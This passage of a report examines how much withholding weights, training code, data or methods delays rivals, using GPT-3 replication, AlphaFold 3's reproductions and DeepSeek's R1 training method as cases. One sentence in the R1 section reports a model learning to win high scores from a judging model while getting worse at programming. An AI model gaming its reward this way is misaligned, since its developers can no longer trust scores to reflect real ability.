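These figures limit what old weights can be worth. Nobody has reason to pay much more than $40 for a model of GPT-2's ability, except to save trouble, and GPT-2 itself is free. If the cost of matching a model that took $43 million to train fell at the same rates, it would be about $440,000 after five years at Karpathy's rate, or about $2 million at the slower one. This is only an illustration, since a rate measured on one small model may not apply to large ones. But if costs fall at anything like this pace, withholding weights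 keeps a well-funded rival from matching a given level of ability for a few years at most, and a hobbyist for somewhat longer. It protects a developer's lead only if the developer keeps training better models.

### GPT-3 and the cost of each missing part

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper gave the architecture and most of the training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code.

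Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at Rethink Priorities, studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3. His series of essays, which includes *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022) and *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), covers nine models roughly similar to GPT-3, a category he defined partly by a minimum of 10^23 operations of training compute. For each model, Cottier recorded what the developer had published and estimated how much sooner or later other models would have appeared if the developer had made different choices about what to publish.

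Most of the evidence on delay comes from two projects. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. That May, Meta released OPT-175B, which is the same size as GPT-3. Cottier's estimates follow, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Part | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, if OpenAI had published it | 2 months sooner (1 to 6 months) | 2 weeks sooner (1 to 6 weeks) |
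| Large datasets and data-processing code, which were lacking | 4 weeks' delay (1 to 10 weeks) | no estimate |
| Training settings, which OpenAI did publish | 2 weeks saved (0 to 6 weeks) | no estimate |

These numbers are judgements based on project records, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published its code in 2021. EleutherAI's volunteers began their code repository in December 2020 and worked on it regularly for more than a year. Cottier reasoned that GPT-3's source code would have saved them a significant fraction of that time, but not all of it, because they would still have had to adapt the program to their own hardware. The figure for Meta's OPT-175B is smaller because the project's logbook covers only about 11 weeks and a large company has its own engineers and software. Cottier based the data estimate mainly on the several days it had taken to remove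 duplicates from the Pile, EleutherAI's own collection of text, and assumed that producing the whole dataset took at least ten times as long.

The estimate for training settings shows how much judgement is involved. Cottier's own first guess was that finding good settings takes 35% of the compute for a model like GPT-3. A researcher with experience of such projects thought it was more like 10%. Cottier gave the researcher's view three times as much weight:

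(3 × 10% + 1 × 35%) / 4 ≈ 16%

If OpenAI had disclosed no settings, developers could have borrowed them from other published models, so Cottier halved the estimate to 8%, with an interval from 1% to 20%. For a training run the size of OPT-175B, which Cottier estimated cost about $6 million, the few lines of settings in the GPT-3 paper may therefore have saved the next team roughly $440,000.

### Why training code was harder to replace than data

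According to these estimates, the lack of training code delayed EleutherAI about twice as long as the lack of data. This is evidence against the simple argument that data and compute are valuable and code matters little. The intervals overlap, however, so the lack of data may have caused the longer delay. Both delays were also longer than they would have been for a professional team, because most of the volunteers worked far less than full time. Even so, the record of a year's steady programming suggests that code was not the easy part.

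The architecture was indeed easy, because GPT-3's design differed little from GPT-2's, which was already public. But EleutherAI also needed a program that could train a network too large for any single chip. A common method of training uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program must store the weight, its latest gradient and running averages. For 20 billion weights that makes 320 gigabytes, while the largest data-centre chips of the time had 80. The program therefore has to split the network among many chips and pass results between them at every step. A mistake in this code may make the model learn slightly worse without causing a crash, so the team may not find out until it has used weeks of computing time.

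EleutherAI could assemble its text from public sources without funding, and anyone can check a dataset by reading samples of it. Cottier similarly explains that collecting and processing data seems easier than writing efficient, bug-free training software. So the claim that code gives little away is true of GPT-3's architecture code but not of its training code, at least when the recipient is a small team in 2021.

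Training code that could save volunteers two months could save a large company like Google almost no time. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already had private programs that did the same job.

Access to the weights would have let outsiders use and fine-tune GPT-3 without solving these engineering problems. But Cottier concluded that the open release of GPT-3-like weights probably did little to speed up the development of more advanced models, since their developers need compute and skilled people more than they need an older model's weights. Training code and published methods, by contrast, help outsiders build new models as well as reproduce existing ones.

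### Compute and talent as the main limits

Cottier identified access to enough compute as the biggest obstacle, ahead of any of the delays in the table. The need for skilled staff also limited who could take part. Cottier found that only well-funded companies, or collaborations that included companies, universities and governments, had produced models like GPT-3. EleutherAI's volunteers, for example, eventually had working code, a good dataset and a sponsor's hardware, but stopped at about a ninth of GPT-3's size, too small to meet the study's definition of a GPT-3-like model.

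The two limits are connected. Engineers who can make a training run efficient reduce the compute it needs, and a group with plenty of compute can more easily recruit such engineers. Asking whether EleutherAI lacked code or talent is somewhat artificial, because training code is partly a record of what talented people have worked out, and a team that receives the code needs fewer of those people.

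Meta had both money and staff, but still took two years to follow GPT-3. Cottier later wrote that OPT-175B would probably not count as a successful replication if the research were redone. That weakens the two-week estimate, which covers only how much sooner Meta would have finished OPT-175B, not how much longer it would have needed to match GPT-3 fully.

### How far the estimates apply today

Cottier's figures are one author's best guesses about a handful of projects, and Cottier called them highly uncertain. The conditions behind them have also changed, in some ways that would raise the figures and others that would lower them.

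Compute for a model of GPT-3's size has become much cheaper. Karpathy, quoted in Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024), says the GPT-3 models were each trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23, operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 219,000 hours, which would cost about $600,000 at the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported for October 2026. That is a tenth of Cottier's estimate for OPT-175B, before counting any improvement in methods.

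Training code for models of this kind is also easy to find. EleutherAI and Meta published theirs, and *nanochat* contains a complete small example. A small team rebuilding GPT-3 now would not lose two months for lack of a program. AI agents can do some of the remaining work. In March 2026 Karpathy's automated system, experimenting on a smaller model, found all the changes that cut *nanochat*'s training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That spring the company Prime Intellect tested coding agents on a version of the speed contest and found them very good at tuning settings and combining known methods. The agents had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving, though later agents may do better.

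Replacing the missing parts could cost a team trying to rival today's leading models far more than it would have in 2021. The GPT-3 paper disclosed its training settings, but Cottier expected the top developers to become more secretive, which fits how little is publicly known about current methods. Data may be harder to replace too. GPT-3 learned mainly from web text that others could collect, whereas much of a current model's ability comes from post-training on examples and tasks that its developer commissioned or built. Code may therefore not rank above data for a team trying to match such a model, though it probably still does where the data are public and the training program is not.

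## AlphaFold 3: rebuilding a withheld model from public data

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its drug-design spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3 but withheld its code and weights. It was the best program in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules. The training data were public, and several outside groups built models of similar ability before the end of the year. That was much faster than the two years Meta took to follow GPT-3, mostly because the data were easier to get and the model was far smaller.

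### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so a chemist designing one wants to know where every atom will sit once the drug binds. Determining this by experiment is slow. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, could predict the shape of a single protein. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions or small molecules such as drugs.

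The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain and a text formula for each small molecule, or ligand. Software then searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in a protein have tended to change together during evolution, they are probably close in space. The main part of the network, a stack of 48 blocks, uses such clues to estimate how every pair of molecular units in the complex is related. A second part, the diffusion module, starts with random positions for all the atoms and corrects them step by step. It learns to do this by recovering the true positions from known structures with random noise added.

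One test of the result is PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with bound ligands. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, by a root-mean-square average. AlphaFold 3 did much better than traditional docking programs, even though they used the protein's true structure as an input. It also did much better than RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an academic model that did not use that structure.

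AlphaFold 3 was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive of structures that biologists have determined by experiment. The archive is public because scientists built it as a shared resource, and journals generally require researchers to deposit a new structure before publishing a paper about it. Its contents are under CC0, which removes copyright restrictions on commercial and non-commercial use, so any competitor could have trained on the same structures. AlphaFold 3's lead came largely from its methods and compute, which is evidence against the view that a model's ability depends only on its data and scale.

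### A protest, then a partial release

The paper's supplement contained tables of training settings and pseudocode, which outlines each algorithm's steps for human readers but cannot be run on a computer. Scientists could use the model itself only through a free website that barred commercial use and accepted only certain ligands.

Many scientists objected that they could not check or build on the result. More than 1,000 signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. The letter, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), warned that the pseudocode "will require months of effort to turn into workable code". *Nature*, which had published the paper, replied that its decisions about code take account of biosecurity, among other things. But an opinion article in Undark pointed out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its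 reason. The company had spoken of balancing research access against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to look for drugs.

Within days of the letter, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The first version of the code is dated 11 November 2024 in the release notes of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold v3.0.2*. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as inference code, which runs a trained model but does not train one.

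The code, the weights and the model's predictions each have different terms. The table combines Google DeepMind's repository page for *AlphaFold 3* with the request form for the weights.

| Part | Who may use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | anyone, including companies | Apache 2.0; at first a non-commercial Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) |
| Weights | approved applicants from non-commercial organisations | only directly from Google, at its sole discretion; no commercial activity; no sharing outside the organisation |
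| Outputs | non-commercial organisations and people acting on their behalf, for non-commercial purposes | users may publish and adapt them, but the terms stay attached; no training of similar models on them |

AlphaFold 3 is therefore not an open-weight model. Google also puts a unique identifier in each applicant's copy of the weights, which should help it trace a leak. The ban on training similar models is a ban on distillation. Because the terms still apply when outputs are shared, a drug company can't avoid them by using predictions that a university has published. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different chips, is an example. Its code is under the MIT licence and its input data are free for any use with attribution, but its predicted structures are still limited to non-commercial use, two years after Google released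 the weights.

Google has loosened its terms most for the inference code. A company may now build the code into a product, but the code cannot make predictions without weights.

### The reproductions

Drug companies could not use AlphaFold 3 at all, so they had a strong reason to want a substitute. By November 2024, according to CBIRT, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery all had their own versions, and a smaller firm, Ligo Biosciences, had released a less capable one without restrictions. The best-known reproductions are these:

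| Model | Developer | Public release | Time after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months | restricted at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | MIT |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and partners | June 2025 | 13 months | MIT |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold, a non-profit consortium | October 2025 | 17 months | Apache 2.0 |
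| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | early 2026 | about 21 months | Apache 2.0 |

Voss (2026) gives the October date for OpenFold3 in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, and the model's download page, *OpenFold3*, lists its licence. ByteDance's licence covers both code and weights, according to *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1*. Protenix's package page, *Protenix*, describes the model as a "trainable" reproduction, so users can train it, which they cannot do with Google's inference code.

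Boltz-1 has the best-documented history. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that two graduate students led the project, which took four months. The preprint appeared nine days after Google released AlphaFold 3's code, so the team must have done nearly all of the work from the published description.

In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues report training their model for 68,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, or 8.7 million examples in total. AlphaFold 3 had trained for nearly 150,000 steps on batches of 256, or about 38 million examples. The team estimated that AlphaFold 3 had used roughly four times as much computing time. Even a quarter of DeepMind's compute was more than a university laboratory usually has. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Democratizing science*, most academic experiments in the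 field use only a handful of chips at once, and the team had to ask the US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics, for more.

Saving computation probably made Boltz-1 less accurate on large complexes. These models train on pieces cut from large complexes because the computation in the main part of the network grows with the cube of a piece's length. AlphaFold 3's last training stage used pieces of 768 tokens, and Boltz-1's used 512, which cuts that computation by about 70% per example. Boltz-1 sometimes placed whole chains on top of one another, and its developers suspected that the short pieces had kept it from learning how large complexes fit together. However, AlphaFold 3 occasionally makes the same mistake.

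### How close the copies came

Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 got 77% of the 428 PoseBusters complexes right, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. This is a tie, because the difference is about four complexes.

The first version of the Boltz-1 paper claimed "AlphaFold3-level accuracy" on less direct evidence. Its developers had asked Google for AlphaFold 3's weights but had not yet received them, so they compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1 instead. The two were about equally accurate on 520 recent PDB structures and on 72 from CASP15, the 2022 round of the field's regular prediction contest. Boltz-1 did better on the contest's ligands, but only 15 of the targets had any. Boltz-1 should therefore be close to AlphaFold 3 if Chai-1 is, but small differences can add up across the two comparisons.

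Later assessments suggest that a gap remained. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models at predicting structures, though it considers the Boltz models more useful in other ways. For example, Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target. Apheris, a company that offers these models to drug developers, describes Protenix-v1 as the first fully open model to match AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cut-off date and model size. If that is right, the earlier models fell slightly short under those conditions.

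How long secrecy protected DeepMind's lead therefore depends on what a rival needed. A company that wanted a good commercial substitute waited four to six months, or a little longer if Chai-1's first licence didn't suit it, while one that insisted on equal accuracy under strict conditions may have waited nearly two years.

### What the description gave away, and what it left out

The MIT team began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, so they did not have to work out the overall design, inputs and training procedure themselves. Since the data were also public, they mainly needed to supply working code, compute and knowledge of the data's quirks.

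Pseudocode is still not the same as code. In the published outline, one kind of layer in the diffusion module applies two operations, A and B, to its current values x and adds the results:

x ← A(x) + B(x)

Boltz-1 applies them one after the other, and adds each result to what was already there:

x ← x + A(x), then x ← x + B(x)

In the second version, B can use A's output, and the original values carry through to the next layer, which usually makes a deep network easier to train. Wohlwend and colleagues found that this version worked better. They also suspected that some of their apparent improvements only corrected mistakes in DeepMind's write-up. With the real code, they could have checked this immediately. Without it, they had to run experiments, and they had the resources to do so only on a smaller version of the model.

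The data also took skill to use. The PDB is inconsistent after decades of contributions from thousands of biologists, and some entries list overlapping ligands in the same place, perhaps as alternatives. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of the two students, told MIT News that much of the work was "pure domain knowledge" and that there were no shortcuts. The team also used about 270,000 structures from a dataset that the OpenFold project had published with its reproduction of AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 was therefore quick to copy partly because others had already copied its predecessor and shared the results.

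Rebuilding the model took months of effort, as the protest letter had forecast. By publishing the method, DeepMind gave up much of the lead it was protecting by withholding the weights. It could have kept that lead longer by publishing less, but *Nature* would have had even more trouble justifying the paper.

### Why the case may not carry over to language models

AlphaFold 3 performs one narrow task with measurable right answers, so a team rebuilding it can compare each prediction with an experimental structure and soon find out if something is wrong. A general-purpose language model does thousands of different things, many of them hard to score, so a copy may match it on the usual tests and still be worse at the work people want from it.

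No archive like the PDB exists for most of what a leading language model learns in post-training. Scientists spent decades and a great deal of public money determining the structures in the PDB, and reproducing AlphaFold 3 would be extremely expensive if a company had to pay for that work again. AlphaFold 3 and its early reproductions are also small, with well under a billion weights each, fewer than the full GPT-2, so a donation of computing time was enough to train one of them.

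Compute requirements may not stay moderate, even in this field. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance project, already scales such models up. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, has released ESMFold2, an open model for predicting complexes, alongside a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

### Is the value moving to private data?

If anyone can download a good structure predictor, a drug company needs something else to gain an advantage over its competitors. One candidate is the unpublished structures and binding measurements from its own projects. These often involve the kinds of molecule it wants to predict, which may be rare in the PDB.

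BioPharma Dive's *Why today's leading drug developers are fine-tuning open models* (2026) describes companies training open models further on such data. Apheris offers software that lets companies compare Protenix-v1, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 on their own confidential targets. The BioPharma Dive article is sponsored and Apheris is selling a product, so both are better evidence of demand than of how much the private data help. This fine-tuning requires weights that a company may lawfully use and change, which AlphaFold 3's terms rule out. The open reproductions therefore make private data more useful to the companies that hold them.

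Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 that its own drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of protein–ligand complexes. The gain could come from private data, better methods or more compute, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Investors seem to value what the company has kept private. According to Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Isomorphic raised $5 billion that year, while Boltz, which makes the open models of the same name, raised $110 million. The comparison is loose because Isomorphic is also paying to develop drugs, and $110 million is still a lot to invest in a company whose best-known models are free.

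Some researchers are trying to make more of the missing data public. The OpenBind project has released 717 new structures of proteins with bound ligands, together with an open model (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Voss describes a larger partnership, LIGAND-AI, which began in January 2026 and aims to build open datasets that AI could use to propose drug candidates by 2035. If such projects succeed, companies will find it harder to keep an advantage based on private measurements. However, 717 structures are few compared with the more than 200,000 in the PDB.

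## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: weights and methods published, data withheld

DeepMind described AlphaFold 3's method but withheld its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both for two large language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but withheld the training data. Since anyone could download the models, few outsiders needed to rebuild them to use them. Other developers mainly wanted to copy R1's training method, which takes about a page to explain. If that method is very valuable, the claim that publishing code gives little away has a major exception.

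### What DeepSeek published

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of the weights are in "experts", separate blocks from which the model selects a few for each token. R1 is the same network after further training to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Part | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes, under DeepSeek's own licence | yes, under the MIT licence |
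| Code to run the model | yes | yes |
| Description of the training | detailed, with most settings | method in January 2025, many settings later |
| Complete training code | no | no |
| Training data | no | no |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the architecture, the learning rate at each stage and the techniques that kept 2,048 chips busy. It gives much less detail about the training data, which comprised 14.8 trillion tokens and included more mathematics, programming and languages than the data for DeepSeek's previous model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeek-R1* that the text came from web pages and e-books. The OSAI Index, which compares the openness of AI models, describes V3's pre-training data as undocumented apart from its size. The Brown students could imitate GPT-2's dataset because OpenAI had disclosed its rule for choosing pages, but DeepSeek disclosed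 no such rule.

DeepSeek has disclosed a little more about the much smaller datasets it used in post-training. An expanded version of the R1 paper describes them in detail and announces their release, but gives the address as "xxx".

In late February 2025 DeepSeek also published several of the programs behind its training and services, but not the full training system that joins them. DualPipe schedules work so that chips calculate while they exchange data, DeepEP passes tokens between experts on different chips, and DeepGEMM multiplies grids of 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek said the core of DeepGEMM was about 300 lines of code. EleutherAI's volunteers had spent a year writing their own programs of these kinds.

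DeepSeek was still releasing weights and methods in December 2025. Its flagship model at the time, V3.2, has 685 billion weights and came with a technical report and an MIT licence, according to Willison (2025). DeepSeek trained V3.2 on answers from specialist models it had built, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, the method it had used for R1.

### From a custom licence to MIT

V3's first licence allowed commercial use but banned certain purposes, including any military use. Anyone who passed on a modified version, or another model distilled from V3, had to impose the same bans on its users. For R1, DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence, a short licence that allows almost anything as long as the copyright notice stays attached. DeepSeek also stated that people could use R1's outputs to train other models, which Google forbids for AlphaFold 3. In March 2025 DeepSeek released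 an update of V3 under the MIT licence too.

With a standard licence, a company's lawyers don't have to review new terms, and a start-up that builds on the model doesn't have to enforce someone else's list of banned uses. This probably helped R1 spread. By September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and it was the most popular open-weight model there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

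Other Chinese developers soon chose similar terms. Zhipu moved from a custom licence to MIT, and Baidu, which had kept its leading models closed, released ERNIE 4.5 under Apache 2.0. This made commercial sense, because a developer choosing between two free models of similar quality will tend to avoid the one with extra conditions. R1's success may have persuaded them, but they were also competing with one another, and the two influences are hard to separate. The trend was not permanent, since Moonshot later attached revenue-based terms to Kimi K3.

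### What the models cost

DeepSeek reported the computing time for both models on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It converted the hours into dollars at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
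| R1-Zero, the experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The pre-training figure is plausible. At six operations per active weight per token, V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations. Dividing that by 2.66 million chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a little below the speed assumed for the 7-billion-weight example at the start.

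But the table covers only the final runs. The V3 report excludes earlier research and the smaller experiments DeepSeek used to choose its architecture, methods and data. The R1 figures leave out trial runs on a 30-billion-weight model. The table also omits salaries and data collection. V3's post-training looks especially cheap because the $10,000 excludes the cost of making an early R1-series model, from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability.

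In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on the model itself, but said it had spent billions on the research and other work around it, much as American companies had. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so his estimate of DeepSeek's spending is not neutral. But he is right to separate the two costs. Repeating the runs might cost about $6 million for a team that already had DeepSeek's code, data and settings, and a team without them would have to spend much more.

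### How R1 learned to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and strengthening whatever earns a reward. Developers had mostly used it to make chatbots more helpful, with rewards based on people's judgements. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer and programming tasks with a set of tests. It started from V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. Each training step for R1-Zero went as follows:

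1. The training program took 32 problems, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each, first reasoning and then giving a final answer.
2. A checking program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer.
3. The training program compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem, to give a score called the advantage: A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.
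4. It then adjusted the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit called the clip ratio kept any one step from changing these probabilities too much.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, and we ignore the second reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model learns more from a rare success than from a common failure. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

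DeepSeek calls this procedure group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The usual alternative trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer and included more checks for mistakes, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate.

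R1-Zero's output also mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on all of these examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time. R1's score was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's, but it was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and writing.

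The method has two important limits. First, it needs a reliable way to check answers. When Guo and colleagues rewarded answers that another model judged helpful, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, because it was learning to get high scores from the judging model. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

The starting model's ability also matters. Reinforcement learning barely improved the AIME scores of general models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. A 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1. For a small developer, a strong model's answers were therefore more useful than the method used to train that model.

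Some researchers at OpenAI suspected that R1 owed its ability to distillation from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be poor evidence for the value of DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its paper for *Nature* that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it accepted that V3's web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues also tried the method on a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This shows that the method can work without a reasoning model to copy, though it doesn't prove where R1's data came from.

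### Rebuilding R1

Within days of R1's release, the company Hugging Face started a project to build the parts that DeepSeek had withheld. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* set out three steps: reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then run the whole training sequence from a base model to a finished one.

The released weights made the first step much easier. Hugging Face's team could run R1 on public problems and keep the solutions that passed a check, so it didn't need DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. In May 2025, after four months of work, it published 350,000 such solutions in mathematics, programming and science, along with a 7-billion-weight model trained on them. The model roughly matched the one DeepSeek had distilled at that size.

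The other two steps went less well. Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1*, a record of the project's code, shows that in spring 2026 Hugging Face still described the project as a work in progress and had not changed the code for about seven months. Open-R1 had supplied a good substitute for the missing post-training data but had not fully reproduced R1.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in its test. Their first attempt, with plain GRPO, scored 30% on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47%. They suspected that DeepSeek's January paper had left out important details. After several changes to the procedure, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they published their code and data.

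The most useful change was to replace any problem on which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed, since such problems teach the model nothing. This raised the score from 42% to 50%. Another change loosened the upper limit on how far one step could raise a token's probability. The expanded R1 paper later disclosed DeepSeek's own clip ratio, which sets this limit, and called its role crucial because too low a value made the model worse and too high a value could make training unstable.

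Both changes take only a few lines of code, and the second mostly just changes a number. Together with the others, they raised the same starting model's score from 30% to 50%. A description can therefore include a method's main idea but omit much of what makes it work. The DAPO group needed about two months to work out the missing details, though only on a model one-twentieth the size of R1.

### What a few lines of code can be worth

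DeepSeek's work on V3 includes an even cleaner example. Each of V3's expert layers has 256 experts to choose from and uses 8 for each token. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its real task. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable number b, which the program adds to the expert's score when it chooses the 8. After every training step the program updates it:

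- if the expert received too many tokens, new b = old b − 0.001
- if it received too few, new b = old b + 0.001

To test the rule, DeepSeek trained two models with 229 billion weights on the same 578 billion tokens, one with the usual penalty and one with the new rule. The new rule raised the score on a programming test from 40.2% to 46.3% and on a school mathematics test from 70.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it on a general knowledge test from 68.3% to 67.2%. Both models had the same data and compute, which the original argument treats as the source of a model's ability, so the differences in score came from a two-line rule.

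Many such improvements together can greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses 11 times as many weights per token as V3 and was trained on a similar amount of text, so its training took about ten times as much computation. V3-Base still did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's comparison. The architecture and training methods must explain much of this, though better data may explain part of it.

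Amodei estimated the value of this kind of knowledge in March 2025, at the event where he discussed DeepSeek's costs. Asking the US government to help protect AI companies from industrial espionage, he said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, and he had a reason to make the threat sound serious, but the figure is plausible. If a company spends $1 billion a year on training, a trick that gets the same results with 10% less compute saves it $100 million a year.

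Estimates of overall progress are consistent with this. Amodei said that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling about sixfold a year. The estimate is based on a statistical model that places AI models and tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests.

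We can use these rates to estimate the value of a lead. If the compute needed falls sixfold in a year, it falls by about 14% in a month. A developer whose methods are one month ahead could then match the results of a rival's $1 billion training budget for about $140 million less. At Amodei's slower rate, the saving would be about $110 million. With budgets this large, we would therefore expect secrets to be worth roughly $100 million, although a month's progress usually comes from many small improvements, and probably from better data as well as better code.

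Developers also need a lot of compute to find out which methods work. To test the rule for balancing experts, for instance, DeepSeek had to train two large models that it did not intend to release.

### How long a method stays valuable

Training methods like these don't stay secret for long. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that produced similar scores, and the idea soon spread. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

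People also carry methods between companies. A company can protect its weights with passwords and guards, but it can't make a former employee forget small details, such as that a certain setting should be 10. The R1 paper's author list marks several contributors who have since left DeepSeek. One of them, Luo Fuli, joined Xiaomi, which develops its own language models.

A method is also worth little to someone without the compute to use it. One that cuts costs by 10% saves $100 million on a $1 billion budget, but only $10,000 on a budget of $100,000. Amodei made a similar point about DeepSeek, arguing that however cheap it becomes to train a model of a given quality, a company that spends more on chips will still get a better model. A published method therefore saves the most money for the companies with the most chips, and most of these are the developer's direct competitors.

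These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. A four-month lead is valuable in a market where a model may be out of date within a year, and DAPO's first result suggests that rivals need additional time to make a published method work. Publishing training methods can therefore give away a lot, even if the methods are short, provided they are new and readers can afford to use them.

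Releasing weights makes methods affordable to more people. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $200,000 in computing time, but it started from a base model that cost over $5 million. DeepSeek published that base model, so a university or a small company can try the method, or an improvement on it, without paying for pre-training.

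## What counts as open source: the Open Source AI Definition and the EU AI Act

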